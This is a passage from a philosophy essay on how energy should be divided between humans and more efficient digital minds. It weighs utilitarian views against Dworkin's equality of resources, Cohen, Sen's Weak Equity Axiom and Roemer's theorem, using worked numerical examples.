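If each new group starts at the steep end of the curve, people could improve the world by oppressing bald people slightly, which would turn them into a separate group. Hong avoids this by holding that worlds with different groups can't be ranked against each other. Nobody then has a reason to create super-beneficiaries. If they do exist, letting humanity die out would still make things worse, because the human group will have existed either way. But his view also implies that oppressing bald people doesn't make the world worse, which he admits is unsavoury.

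Even if all this works, it protects humanity as a whole but not each human. In the basic version of the view, Hong adds up the welfare within a group, so the human share could go entirely to the humans who convert resources best. Someone who needs dialysis would be in the same position relative to other humans as H is relative to D. Hong allows for giving extra weight to worse-off members of a group, which would help, but the reason for that weight would be concern for individuals.

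### Giving humans 0.01 per cent

Shulman and Bostrom look for a division that both humans and super-beneficiaries could accept. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider the third option about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich. They recommend making the third option more likely at the expense of the other two, partly to hedge against moral error and partly to avoid conflict.

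Mathers objected that they never explain the 90 per cent figure. A very rich economy doesn't by itself make a ten-thousandth of its resources nearly as good as all of them. He supposed they were relying on diminishing returns once everyone has a high standard of living. But Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, had suggested that a technologically advanced society might find expensive new ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being. Mathers didn't think the two papers contradict each other, since both are tentative.

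He was right to ask for the missing step, because diminishing returns alone aren't enough for the compromise to work. If human welfare rises with the square root of resources, a ten-thousandth of the resources gives humans only 1 per cent of the welfare they would get from all of them, however rich the world is. If welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, humans can reach 90 per cent only if having all the resources would give each of them about 10⁴⁰ times what a neutral life needs. If welfare has a ceiling, as in the last row of the table, 100,000 times is enough. So the compromise needs both great wealth and human welfare that levels off almost completely. With only 101 units to share, H would get about 0.01 units and be little better off than with none.

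The arrangement also requires utilitarians to accept less than what they think best. As long as super-beneficiaries gain more from the next unit of resources than humans do, giving them the last 0.01 per cent would still increase total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that the harder problem is keeping the arrangement stable once one side could overrun the other.

### The mind that gets nothing

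A person can sensibly accept a loss for a larger gain within their own life, as when they go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes utilitarianism as extending this reasoning from different moments in one life to the lives of different people. But the dental patient also receives the benefit, whereas H bears the loss and gets nothing in return when D gets all the energy.

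Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that the most serious version of this complaint is that utilitarians treat people's interests as interchangeable means to a larger total. He concedes that some versions of utilitarianism are open to that charge but argues that others aren't. A utilitarian can regret what H loses and care about it for H's own sake, but the regret doesn't change how the energy is divided.

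The objection doesn't depend on the difference in conversion rates, which makes H's case look like a conflict between fairness and efficiency. Suppose we divide the 101 units between two copies of D, with constant returns. An equal split produces 10,100 units of welfare, and so does giving one copy everything. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the equal split. An egalitarian thinks the copy with nothing has a complaint, even though no other division would have produced more welfare.

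## Equal resources

The copy of D that gets nothing can complain that its claim to the energy was as good as the other copy's. Dworkin thought people who differ in what they need and want can make the same complaint. If everyone's life matters equally and nobody owns the resources yet, each person should have an equal share to make a life with. In two 1981 articles, Dworkin argued that equal welfare is the wrong goal, then explained what an equal share is when people want different things and have different abilities.

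### The father's will

Dworkin starts with a wealthy man dividing his estate among his five children. One child is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to go into politics, one is a poet with humble needs, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants their lives to go equally well, he will leave them different amounts. If he wants them to have equal resources, and they are already about equally rich, he may just split the money into five equal shares.

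The argument for equal welfare is that money matters only for what it does for people, so equalising bank balances seems to confuse the means with the end. Equal welfare also explains why the blind child should get more than the others. But the playboy also needs more money to reach the same welfare, and Dworkin thinks most people would refuse to give someone a larger share because he likes champagne and the others like beer. The politician's and the sculptor's claims to a larger share fall between these two.

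H also needs more than D to reach the same welfare, but we cannot tell from H's numbers whether H resembles the blind child or the playboy.

### Which kind of welfare?

A father who wants equal welfare also has to decide what counts as welfare. Suppose it is the satisfaction of preferences. Dworkin points out that a bigot may prefer that black people have less than white people. A fair society would disappoint him, and equal welfare would then require giving him extra money to make up for it. Other preferences are harmless but have nothing to do with the person's own life. Dworkin's character Charles cares more than anything about endangered species, and the government builds a dam that wipes one out. Charles was entitled to a vote and a hearing, but hardly to the huge payment needed to bring his satisfaction back up to everyone else's.

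That leaves preferences about one's own life. Some people choose modest goals because they want to succeed at something, and others choose nearly impossible goals because they want the challenge. Equalising their rates of success would move money from the first group to the second, even though the second group doesn't much value success. Equalising enjoyment has the same problem. Two scholars may both love their work but differ in how much pleasure they would give up for it, so making them equally happy could make them less equal in what one of them values more than pleasure.

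Resources should not be distributed to make people judge their lives equally successful as a whole. Dworkin imagines Jack and Jill, who have the same health, money, enjoyment and achievements. Jack thinks any busy and engaged life is full of value, while Jill thinks hers has very little. It would be absurd to take money from Jack so that Jill could rate her life slightly higher, because they differ only in their beliefs about value. Likewise, if D rates its life 100 times as high as H rates its own only because D's designers gave it generous standards, that gives H no claim to D's energy.

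Dworkin thinks a difference in overall success matters to justice only if one person has more to *reasonably* regret than another. People can reasonably regret having had less than their fair share, but not having lacked superhuman powers or an unfairly large fortune. So we have to know what a fair share is before we can measure reasonable regret. Suppose a fair share is an equal share of resources, and Jill has one but still has more to regret than Jack. Transferring resources from Jack to Jill would leave him with less than his fair share, by the same standard used to justify the transfer.

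This argument works only against someone who measures welfare by reasonable regret. A hedonist can add up pleasures without first deciding who is entitled to what, and needs to answer only the weaker objection that people value pleasure to different degrees. The example of H and D also relies on a measure of welfare that applies to both. Given such a measure, Dworkin's best argument against equal welfare is about what D would lose if H were brought up to D's level.

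### Louis and Jude

Suppose a society has achieved equal welfare, and everyone happens to have equal wealth. Louis now trains himself to like rare foods and old claret, and can no longer be as happy as other people on the same income. Equal welfare requires the others to give him more. Dworkin thinks this would be unfair, since Louis already has his fair share and would be enlarging it at other people's expense.

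Jude has such modest wants that equal welfare gives him much less money than anyone else. Then he reads Hemingway and longs to see the bullfights in Spain. He now needs more money than before, though still less than the others have, and Dworkin thinks he should get it. Jude and Louis have both deliberately acquired a taste that costs more to satisfy, but only Louis is asking for more than an equal share. Anyone who sides with Jude against Louis therefore seems to believe in equal shares already.

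D is an extreme case of Jude. Equal welfare gives it 1 unit of energy out of 101. If D took up a project that needed a lot of energy, it could ask for up to 49.5 more units without taking any of H's equal share. A mind doesn't give up its claim to the rest of its equal share just because its designers made it content with very little.

H differs from Louis because H never chose to need so much energy. Cohen believes that Louis's choice counts against him, so on Cohen's view H could have a strong claim to extra energy. If Dworkin is right that equal shares are what matter, H's lack of choice doesn't support a claim to more unless H's poor conversion rate is itself a shortage of resources.

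### The auction

An equal share is easy to define when there is only one good to divide, but when there are many, identical shares would give vegetarians meat and teetotallers wine that they don't want. Dworkin therefore imagines castaways on an island where nobody owns anything. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are useful only as money, and bids with them for the island's resources. An auctioneer divides any lot into smaller ones if a bidder asks, and adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, which means that nobody prefers someone else's bundle of goods to their own.

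The auction is needed because a division can pass the envy test and still be unfair. Someone in charge of the island could trade everything on it for goods that one castaway hates, and hand out identical piles. Nobody would prefer another pile, but that castaway would have a good complaint. In an auction, every castaway's wishes help determine the lots and their prices. Each person then pays according to how much others wanted what they take, which economists call its opportunity cost. Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) give the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming, which can be equal shares if other people would bid as much for one as for the other.

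If H and D each have 100 clamshells and energy is the only thing for sale, both spend everything, the price settles at just under 2 clamshells a unit, and each gets 50.5 units. D benefits far more from each unit, but it has no more clamshells to bid than H does. If the auction also included farmland and computer chips, H would bid mostly for the farmland and D mostly for the chips, and each could do better than with half of everything.

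H and D each have 50.5 units of energy, so neither has reason to prefer the other's share. But H would want to trade places with D, because H's energy with D's efficiency would produce 5,050 units of welfare instead of 50.5. Whether this counts as envy depends on whether D's efficiency is part of D's bundle. If it is, and energy is the only compensation available, H envies D until H has at least 100 times as much energy as D. With 101 units to divide, that leads to the same division as equal welfare. The economist John Roemer has argued more generally that equal resources lead to equal welfare if resources include everything about a person that affects welfare. To avoid that result, Dworkin has to leave out of the bundle some of what makes people better or worse at turning resources into welfare.

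### Where the resources end and the person begins

Dworkin counts health, strength and talent as personal resources, which belong in the bundle along with money and land, so a handicap is a shortage of resources. Tastes, ambitions and convictions belong to the person, who has to decide what to do with the bundle. The one exception is that Dworkin doesn't hold people responsible for cravings they don't identify with, as Fleurbaey (2007) mentions in passing in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*. A smoker who hates needing cigarettes has something like a handicap, but a wine lover who is glad to love wine is responsible for having an expensive taste.

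It is hard to say whether a human body's need for food and warmth counts as an expensive taste. Cohen describes people who feel the cold more than others and need thick sweaters and a lot of fuel to be comfortable. He says they have expensive tastes in Dworkin's sense, and so lose out when everyone gets equal resources. This criticism seems unfair to Dworkin. Hardly anyone identifies with their sensitivity to cold, and most people who have it would gladly take a pill to get rid of it. If the test is whether people would want to be rid of the need, feeling the cold is more like the smoker's craving than like a love of wine.

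Hunger mostly passes the same test, but appetite often doesn't. Many people would refuse a pill that let them live on a little electricity if it meant never enjoying dinner again. The body's need for calories looks like a shortage of resources, while the love of cooking looks like a taste, so only part of H's poor conversion rate would give H a claim. That part may be small for someone who lives as affluent people do today, because the body uses only a small share of the energy that such a life consumes.

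Whether H's body counts as a handicap also depends on whom H is compared with. Dworkin says that people can reasonably regret lacking the powers and lifespan that most people have, but not lacking the lifespan of Methuselah. Compared with other humans, H lacks nothing, and D's powers are exceptional, as Methuselah's lifespan was. But if most of the population is like D, then D's powers are normal and a body that needs three meals a day is a handicap. Dworkin had only humans in mind, so he didn't need to choose between these comparisons. Comparing H with the whole population fits his theory better, because the envy test compares people with whoever shares the island with them.

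D's efficiency, like H's inefficiency, has mixed sources. Low upkeep and fast thought are like talents. A desire that at least fourteen stars exist is a cheap taste, and Dworkin would no more make D give up resources for it than he would make Jude give up resources for liking a simple life. Two digital minds with the same conversion rate of 100 could therefore owe H different amounts.

Cohen thinks the distinction leaves out something important. He imagines a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Egalitarians would want to pay for the medicine. Yet the man doesn't lack any ability, unless we say that he lacks the ability to avoid pain, and Cohen replies that this is just concern for his welfare in different words. Dworkin could answer that nobody identifies with such pain, so it counts as a shortage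 of resources, as a craving does. But people don't identify with boredom either, or with the way a pleasure fades when they repeat it, and these are among the main reasons that humans might get less welfare from energy than digital minds. If all of them count as shortages of resources, nearly all of the gap between H and D would be a difference in resources.

### Crutches and shares in other people

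Suppose Smith and Jones have the same tastes and abilities, except that Smith can't walk without expensive crutches. Arneson, in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, observes that if they get equal amounts of money, Smith has to spend most of his on crutches, while Jones can spend all of his on other things. It would be strange to call this an equality worth caring about. Dworkin can agree, since he counts legs as resources, so Smith should get the crutches first and then the same amount of money as Jones.

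Arneson thinks this answer has two problems. Crutches may fully restore Smith's ability to walk, but no amount of training or equipment will give everyone the same talents. It is also unclear how much money would make up for a missing talent, because a talent's value depends on what a person wants to do. Lacking a singing voice is a much greater loss to an aspiring opera singer than to an accountant.

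A more drastic solution is to share out the talents themselves. Everybody would start adult life owning an equal share of everybody's time, including their own, and could buy and sell these shares. Suppose that H and D each have 100 hours, and that an hour of D's work sells for 10 units of energy and an hour of H's for 1. Their time is worth 1,100 units in total, so each starts with shares worth 550. That is enough for D to buy only 55 of its own hours. H can buy all of H's own hours for 100 units, spend the remaining 450 on D's other 45 hours, and decide what D does with them.

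Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented and rejected it. Almost everyone wants to control their own time, and the arrangement makes that an expensive taste for anyone whose time is valuable. Arneson writes that a talented woman would be less able to lead the life she wants than an untalented woman who is otherwise just like her. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004), however, argues that Dworkin doesn't describe the auction fully enough to show that it would enslave the talented or make them envious. It also argues that once he gives up the envy test here, he allows an inequality between talented and untalented people that no egalitarian can justify.

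Whoever is right, sharing out talents would do little to offset differences in conversion rates. H can benefit from D's work but not from D's efficiency at turning energy into welfare, because the welfare stays with D. If D could do nothing except enjoy itself, nobody would bid for an hour of its time, so H would gain nothing from owning half of D.

### Hypothetical insurance

Dworkin's own solution starts by distinguishing two kinds of luck. If two people with equal shares go to a casino and one of them wins, the loser would prefer to have the winner's chips. But both had the same money and took the same gamble, so Dworkin sees nothing unfair in the result. If winners had to share with losers, people who want a life that includes gambling couldn't have one. He calls luck in such gambles option luck, and bad luck like an unforeseeable illness brute luck. Insurance turns brute luck into option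 luck, because someone who could have insured a house against earthquakes but spent the money on a holiday has, in a sense, gambled.

People can't buy insurance against a condition they were born with, such as blindness or, in H's case, being human. So Dworkin asks how much insurance people would buy against a condition if they had equal wealth and knew how common it was, but didn't know whether they had it. He thinks the government should collect the premium for the average policy from everyone through taxes and pay the benefit to those who have the condition.

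Insurance has an advantage over telling society to help the worst off, though the philosophers Williams and Otsuka take opposite sides on this in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*. If helping the worst off always comes first, other people have to give up a great deal to give the worst off tiny benefits. If it gets only some priority, someone has to judge how much. Williams thinks the price of insurance could settle that. Equal welfare for H and D illustrates the problem, because moving to it from equal energy raises H's welfare by 49.5 units and lowers D's by 4,950. Someone with an even chance of being either would probably not buy that much cover.

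Pomona College mentions two objections. The first is that people who never bought the hypothetical policy never took a gamble, so it is unclear how the policy could turn their brute luck into option luck. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the policy shows that these people consented to the outcome, but Dworkin can treat the policy as only a way to estimate fair compensation. The second is that the average policy might pay too little to feed, house and clothe a person with a severe disability. Under some assumptions, the policy even takes money away from the disabled person.

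### Andrea and Bob

In *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004) model Dworkin's insurance market with two people, Andrea and Bob. Bob needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to reach the same level of welfare. They stress that this is a disability, not an expensive taste. Both people value wealth by its square root, so they are somewhat cautious about risk. A certain 100 is worth 10 to them, while an even chance of 200 or nothing is worth only about 7.

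A "soul" represents each of them behind a veil of ignorance. It knows what Andrea and Bob are like and how they feel about risk, and thinks it has an even chance of becoming either. The souls have no money, but they can make deals about the wealth they will have later. One soul can promise to give up wealth if it turns out to be Andrea, in return for wealth if it turns out to be Bob, or the other way round. Let *a* be what a soul will have if it becomes Andrea, and *b* what it will have if it becomes Bob. Since *b* does Bob as much good as *b*/2 would do Andrea, the soul wants to make this as large as possible:

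½√*a* + ½√(*b*/2)

A little more wealth brings a soul a gain proportional to 1/√*a* if it lives as Andrea and 1/√(2*b*) if it lives as Bob. These gains are equal when *a* is twice *b*. The other soul wants the same ratio, so the two trade until Andrea is due to get two-thirds of all the wealth and Bob one-third, however much each of them started with.

If there are 3 units of wealth, Andrea gets 2 and Bob gets 1. An equal split would have given Bob 1.5, and equal welfare would have required giving him 2. So the insurance leaves Bob, who is disabled, poorer than an equal split would. The souls agree to it because Andrea gets more welfare from wealth than Bob does, and they are willing to risk being a poor Bob for the chance of being a rich Andrea.

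Moreno-Ternero and Roemer get an even harsher result from the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. Harsanyi's observer knows everyone's attitudes to risk but can't compare how well off different people are, so Moreno-Ternero and Roemer add that information. This time they suppose that Andrea and Bob care only about the average outcome, not about risk. If Andrea gets a share *W* of the wealth, the observer's expected welfare is ½*W* + ½(1 − *W*)/2, or ¼ + *W*/4. That is largest when Andrea gets everything and Bob gets nothing.

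The difference between a third and nothing comes from the attitudes to risk. If Harsanyi's observer used the square root, he would also leave Bob one-third, and if the souls in Dworkin's market were indifferent to risk, they would also trade until Andrea had everything. Fleurbaey explains that when people are exactly alike before they know their luck, an insurance market distributes wealth to maximize the sum of their utilities. If luck affects only what they own, as with fire or theft, the result is equality, because everyone gets the same good from another unit of money. If luck affects how much good the money does them, the better-off person may also gain more from it, and the insurance then pays out to that person.

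For H and D, the factor is 100 instead of two. If D's efficiency multiplies its energy before the square root applies, as Andrea's does with her wealth, then D gets 100 units and H gets 1, the reverse of the division that gives them equal welfare. Souls indifferent to risk would give all 101 units to D. Dworkin wanted an alternative to both utilitarianism and equal welfare, but in this case his insurance market produces the division that utilitarians would choose.

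### How cautious are the buyers?

One reply is that people choosing for a whole lifetime would be more cautious than this. The insurance market would then divide the energy as a utilitarian would if returns diminished quickly. If the souls valued energy by its logarithm, H and D would get equal shares. If its value to them levelled off at a ceiling, H would get more than D, and with still greater caution H's share would approach the 100 units it would get under equal welfare. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer accept that enough caution reverses their result, but they doubt that people are so cautious, since people often risk their lives for little reason. They also dislike the idea that only extremely cautious people are rational.

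But the souls don't have to be extremely cautious to favour Bob over Andrea. They only have to reject, at every level of wealth, an even chance of doubling or halving what they have. Someone who values wealth by its logarithm would be indifferent to that gamble. Many sensible people, including some who take physical risks, would refuse to stake half their lifetime income on a coin toss, but someone who already had enough to be comfortable might well accept. Dworkin's scheme makes the division between H and D depend on people's attitudes to such gambles, and a fair division shouldn't have to depend on that.

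A second reply is that Dworkin would have people insure against particular misfortunes, such as blindness, and not against low welfare as such. Insurers don't sell policies that pay out when the customer turns out to be unusually healthy. If policies can pay out only to people with a disability, Bob does worst when nobody buys one, and he still gets half the wealth, while H gets half the energy. Buyers might still want some cover for H, especially against hunger and cold, because a small payment does a lot of good there.

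This protects H, but it is hard to reconcile with Dworkin's reasons for using a market. The souls in the model would like to bet on being Andrea, and both expect to gain from it. Dworkin let people gamble at the casino because he thought it would be wrong to stop them from leading the risky lives they want. If that is a good reason, he needs to explain why the souls may bet in one direction only. He could say that the insurance is meant to make up for disadvantages. That is sensible, but it relies on a prior belief that disadvantaged people shouldn't end up with less, even though the insurance market was supposed to determine what they should have.

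### Equal before the luck or after it

Even generous insurance may not leave people equal once they know their luck. Someone who goes blind with partial cover will still envy people who can see. Otsuka concludes that insurance falls short of Dworkin's own ideal, since the envy test is supposed to cover personal resources as well as money. Where nothing can fully compensate the victims, he thinks equality of resources would require transfers so large that everyone ends up miserable. He can accept this because he regards equality as one value among several, which others may outweigh. Dworkin calls equality the sovereign virtue, so he can't give that answer. He replied that people should face equal risks but need not end up equal.

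Otsuka tested this with an invented illness. Everyone runs the same risk of a terrible mental disease, and the only insurance is very expensive and covers a treatment that hardly works. Then doctors discover a complete cure that cheap insurance covers. Otsuka thinks the discovery brings society much closer to equal resources. Dworkin has to say that it makes no difference to equality, because everyone faces the same risk before and after it. Williams defends him by distinguishing two uses of the word "unjust". If nobody could have helped the victims, nobody treated them unjustly, and Dworkin's theory is only about how to treat people. We can still say that a world with the cure is fairer and be glad of it. This defense keeps Dworkin's view consistent, but in making it Williams concedes that there is a kind of fairness the theory doesn't describe.

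Williams's positive argument is that making everyone equal after the event amounts to selling everyone the same enormous insurance policy, whether they want it or not. He thinks this is unfair in the same way as auctioning land only in stadium-sized plots when some people want just enough room for a tennis court. People who face equal risks should be free to choose less cover and spend the money on something else. He applies this even to risks that people can't avoid, such as disease, because egalitarians are concerned with being worse off than others, and even people who stay out of a casino can't avoid the risk of being poorer than those who go in and win.

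Otsuka's other objection challenges this. In it, the castaways receive unequal piles of clamshells at random, after a chance to insure against getting a small one. If insurance is enough to make unequal luck fair, the auction that follows should be fair too. Yet Dworkin said that his auction would have no appeal if the castaways had arrived with different amounts of money. Williams answers that the castaways never asked for a lottery, and that imposing one on them is like stealing their property and handing it out at random, which would be unjust even if they could have insured against the theft.

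That is a good answer for the castaways, but it makes insurance less suitable for H and D. Although nobody chose how much energy humans need, designers will deliberately build minds that need much less. If H then has to live alongside those minds on whatever a hypothetical policy pays, H could object that the designers imposed the lottery.

H never faced a lottery, though. Dworkin begins with people who all run the same risk of falling ill at forty and can buy insurance. He then moves to people who already know which of them will fall ill, and argues that they should get what they would have bought if the risk had been equal. Williams doesn't try to defend that second step in full, and the case of H and D depends on it entirely, because H could never have turned out to be D. Fleurbaey rejects the step. He argues that an evaluator who knew everyone's actual situation would have no reason to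 give people more or less because of choices they made for situations that never existed.

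## Equal welfare

With 50.5 units of energy each, H has 50.5 units of welfare and D has 5,050. A defender of equal welfare thinks H already has a complaint, whatever insurance anyone might have bought, because H did nothing to bring this about. Neither mind wants energy for its own sake, and each unit gives D a hundred times as much welfare, so on this view it is a mistake to equalize energy rather than welfare.

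Sen made a similar complaint about the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) measures how well off people are by "primary goods" such as income, wealth and basic liberties. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in this, because Rawls treats goods as if they were advantage itself, when advantage depends on what the goods do for a person. By Rawls's measure, a disabled person on an average income is no worse off than anyone else on that income and has no claim to more. Rawls worried that hard cases like this distort our judgement by making us think about distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen replied that ignoring disability for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Needs also vary with climate, temperament and body size, so the problem extends beyond hard cases to people like H, who isn't ill or injured but has a body that takes a lot of energy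 to look after.

Cohen's kidney patient shows why unequal shares can be fair. She gets a double share, but after paying for dialysis she has no more to spend than anyone else. Cohen thinks the main aim of egalitarians is to stop exploitation and brute luck from determining what people get. H's conversion rate is a matter of brute luck, just as kidney failure is.

Cohen accepts equal welfare only with two amendments. He agrees with Rawls that the pleasure of discriminating against people should count for nothing, but he thinks the natural remedy is to equalise inoffensive welfare rather than give up on welfare. He would also make exceptions for people who choose expensive tastes, but neither amendment affects H.

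### The Weak Equity Axiom

A utilitarian gives Sen's disabled person less income than the "pleasure-wizard". Sen's point is about people who are worse off and also gain less from extra resources, which includes H if returns are constant. Not everyone who is badly off gains less. Someone who can't walk might gain more from the next thousand pounds than someone who can, because it would buy a wheelchair, and a utilitarian would then rightly give the money to the person who can't walk.

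A utilitarian can't avoid this conclusion by giving H's welfare more weight. Multiplying it by 200 would make the sums favour H, but the numbers would then measure how much H's welfare should matter rather than how well H's life is going.

Sen turned the example into a principle, the Weak Equity Axiom. It covers what he calls the pure distribution problem, in which people share a fixed total and each benefits only from their own share. Matsuyama gives Sen's 1974 version in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*: if person *i* is worse off than person *j* whenever they have the same income, the best division gives *i* no less income than *j*. Sen's original 1973 version was stronger and required *i* to get more. His rationale in *Rawls Versus Bentham* (1974) is that someone who is more deprived in other ways shouldn't also have to make do with less income. He proved there that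 utilitarians sometimes violate the axiom.

H is worse off than D whenever they have the same amount of energy, except when both have none. So H must get more than 50.5 of the 101 units under the original version, and at least 50.5 under the later one. Both versions rule out giving everything to D. Equal energy satisfies only the later version, while equal welfare, which gives H 100 units, satisfies both. But the axiom sets no upper limit on H's share, so it also allows H to have all 101 units. The axiom is a good argument against the utilitarian division, but it doesn't establish that welfare should be equal.

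Sen later thought the axiom was stronger than he needed. To reject utilitarianism, one only has to believe that being worse off gives someone *some* claim, to be weighed against how much others would gain. A person who believes this might give H 30 units and D 71. That violates both versions of the axiom, and a utilitarian would still object to it.

### Roemer's theorem

Dworkin could agree that H is worse off than D and still deny that H has fewer resources. Roemer (1986), in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, tried to show that this position is unstable. In his example, Andrea and Bob share some corn, which Andrea enjoys more because her brain has more endorphins. If endorphins are a resource, Andrea and Bob have the same tastes, because they respond in the same way to corn and endorphins, and Bob just has fewer endorphins. We could likewise describe H and D as minds that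 respond identically to energy and "efficiency", and say that H has less efficiency.

Roemer laid down conditions for any rule that divides resources fairly. Roemer (1988), in *Distributing Health*, restates them for an international agency with a budget to divide among countries. In plain words, they are:

- Scope: the rule must give an answer for every possible problem, however many resources there are and however people turn them into welfare, within some technical limits.
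- Efficiency: no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.
- Symmetry: people who are exactly alike get equal shares.
- Monotonicity: if there is more to divide and nothing else changes, nobody ends up with less welfare.
- Consistency: if some of the resources have already gone where the rule sends them, the rule must divide the rest in the same way as before.

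Roemer proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is the one that equalises welfare. If he has described equality of resources correctly, Dworkin's view is equivalent to equality of welfare.

The consistency condition excludes Dworkin's auction, though it sounds harmless. Roemer notes that a market in which everyone starts with equal shares violates it, and the auction is such a market. Suppose H and D bid for farmland and energy. H takes most of the farmland and 20 units of energy, and D takes the other 81. After the farmland changes hands, the auctioneer sells the energy again, giving each bidder 100 new clamshells. This time they get 50.5 units each, but consistency requires 20 and 81. Dworkin can reply that H got little energy the first time because H had spent so much on land, and that the second auction treats the land as if it had been free.

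Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, made a more general version of this reply. Roemer's framework describes a problem by the quantities of goods and the welfare they produce, but not by what the goods are. It therefore leaves out the fact that H already has the farmland, and one bundle can count as bigger than another only by yielding more welfare. If two problems have the same welfare numbers, the consistency condition can require the same division in both, even if one is about medicine and the other about opera tickets. The obvious reason to accept that is a belief that only welfare matters to justice, which Dworkin denies. Scanlon found the same assumption in monotonicity. Someone who believes in equal resources would want nobody's bundle to shrink when there is more to share, but wouldn't have to guarantee that nobody becomes less happy.

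Scanlon's reply succeeds, and Roemer didn't really disagree with its conclusion. He took his theorem to show that a theory of justice has to consider which goods people are sharing, not that everyone should have equal welfare. He also came to doubt the scope condition in practice. An agency that sets a budget every two years faces about a dozen problems in a generation, and could easily satisfy the other conditions in all of them without equalising anything. The same is true of whoever divides 101 units between H and D, since they face only one problem.

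Someone still has to decide which goods count, though. Scanlon agrees that no list is simply given. He would base it on interests that people share even when their preferences differ, such as food, shelter and education. Everyone has an interest in being free to practise a religion, for example, but a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty has no claim to extra money to make up for the guilt. On this approach H has a strong claim to enough energy for food and warmth, though probably not to 100 units. But D needs neither food nor shelter. The less two minds have in common, the shorter the list, and an interest in their own welfare may be one of the few items left on it.

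### A third mind

Equal welfare looks attractive when the choice is between H and D, because both end up with 100 units of welfare. Now add a third mind, T, which gets only 0.01 units of welfare from each unit of energy. T might be an early digital mind on very wasteful hardware. Let *w* be the level of welfare that all three are to have. H needs *w* units of energy to reach it, D needs *w*/100 and T needs 100*w*, so:

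*w* + *w*/100 + 100*w* = 101

This makes *w* just under 1. T gets 99.99 units of energy, H gets 1 and D gets 0.01. Giving T one unit of welfare lowers H and D from 100 units each to 1, which is barely better than a life that is neither good nor bad.

Under strict equality, the welfare that all three share falls towards zero as T's rate does. If T's rate were 0.0001, T would take even more of the energy and all three would have about 0.01 units of welfare. If T's rate were exactly zero, everyone would have nothing. Egalitarians usually avoid that result with a rule that Sen calls leximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Leximin still gives T nearly all the energy if its rate is tiny, but if the rate is zero, energy can't help T, so T gets none and H and D go back to 100 each.

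Sen objected that leximin ignores how much people stand to gain or lose. It prefers welfare levels of 3 and 2 to levels of 4 and 1, just as it prefers them to levels of 10 and 1. It also ignores how many people lose. Given two standard assumptions, even a rule that gives the worse-off person priority over only one better-off person at a time implies leximin. If T's small gain outweighs any loss to H, it then also outweighs the losses of a billion minds like H.

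Each of them would lose little, however, if there were only one T. Suppose there are 50.5 units of energy per mind, and every mind is like either H or T. The table shows the level of welfare everyone would have.

| Minds like T | Equal level of welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 25 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.6 |

Equal welfare may seem so reasonable for kidney patients because there are few of them and they need twice the usual share, not a hundred times. If one person in a thousand needed a double share, providing it would reduce everyone else's welfare by about a tenth of one per cent. Our sympathy for the patients is well founded, but it comes from a case in which others give up very little to make welfare equal.

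Even institutions with egalitarian aims stop short of equalising welfare when doing so is expensive. Roemer studied how the World Health Organization divided its budget in the 1970s and 1980s. Countries turn aid into infant survival at different rates, depending on their clinics, water supplies and governments. Putting the worst-off country first might have meant spending all the money for reducing infant deaths in Sierra Leone, which then had the world's highest infant death rate. The organisation's stated goal was health for all, but when its total budget grew, it gave every region more.

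The organisation's work also suggests a solution. It mostly provided training and expertise, which help a country do more with its other resources. Similarly, if using 10 units of energy could raise T's conversion rate to 1, 91 units would be left, and all three minds could have about 45 units of welfare. This would not help minds whose conversion rate nobody can raise, but where it is possible, a defender of equal welfare should prefer it, so long as T agrees and would still be the same mind afterwards.

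### Limits on T's claim

Cohen would class the objection that equal welfare leaves everyone badly off as non-egalitarian, like the complaint about the cost of dialysis. H, D and T have equal welfare, and the only problem is that they have so little of it. An egalitarian can therefore decide that other values outweigh equality in this case and still hold that welfare is the right thing to equalise.

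Cohen's answer deals with the complaint that total welfare has fallen from 200 to 3, but H can complain without mentioning the total. H loses 99 units for T to gain 1, and H might say that treating the two of them as equals means taking the larger loss more seriously. That seems to be an egalitarian objection in Cohen's sense. Even if it isn't, Cohen's answer leaves largely open who should get the energy. If other values can cut T's share from 99.99 units to 10, or to none, then those values mostly determine the division.

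One could instead cap what any one mind may receive. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005), in *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, observe that giving the "lion's share" to those who convert resources very poorly can seem unfair to everyone else. A cap would prevent this while leaving T almost as well off. In the table, only T's share is capped, and H and D always have equal welfare.

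| | Energy to H | Energy to D | Energy to T | Welfare of H and D (each) | Welfare of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 1 | 1 |
| T gets at most half | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| T gets at most 10 units | 90.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 90.1 | 0.1 |

With a ceiling of half the energy, T loses half a unit of welfare and the others gain 49 each. It is hard to object to that on T's behalf. But the same ceiling would have applied to H before T arrived. Equal welfare gave H 100 of the 101 units of energy. The ceiling would have cut H's share to 50.5 and given D the same amount, making their energy equal.

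A limit on how much one must give up to help someone has the same problem. H must give up 100 units for T to gain one unit of welfare, and H might call that too much. But D must also give up 100 units for H to gain one. So if either kind of limit lets H refuse to help T, it also lets D refuse to help H.

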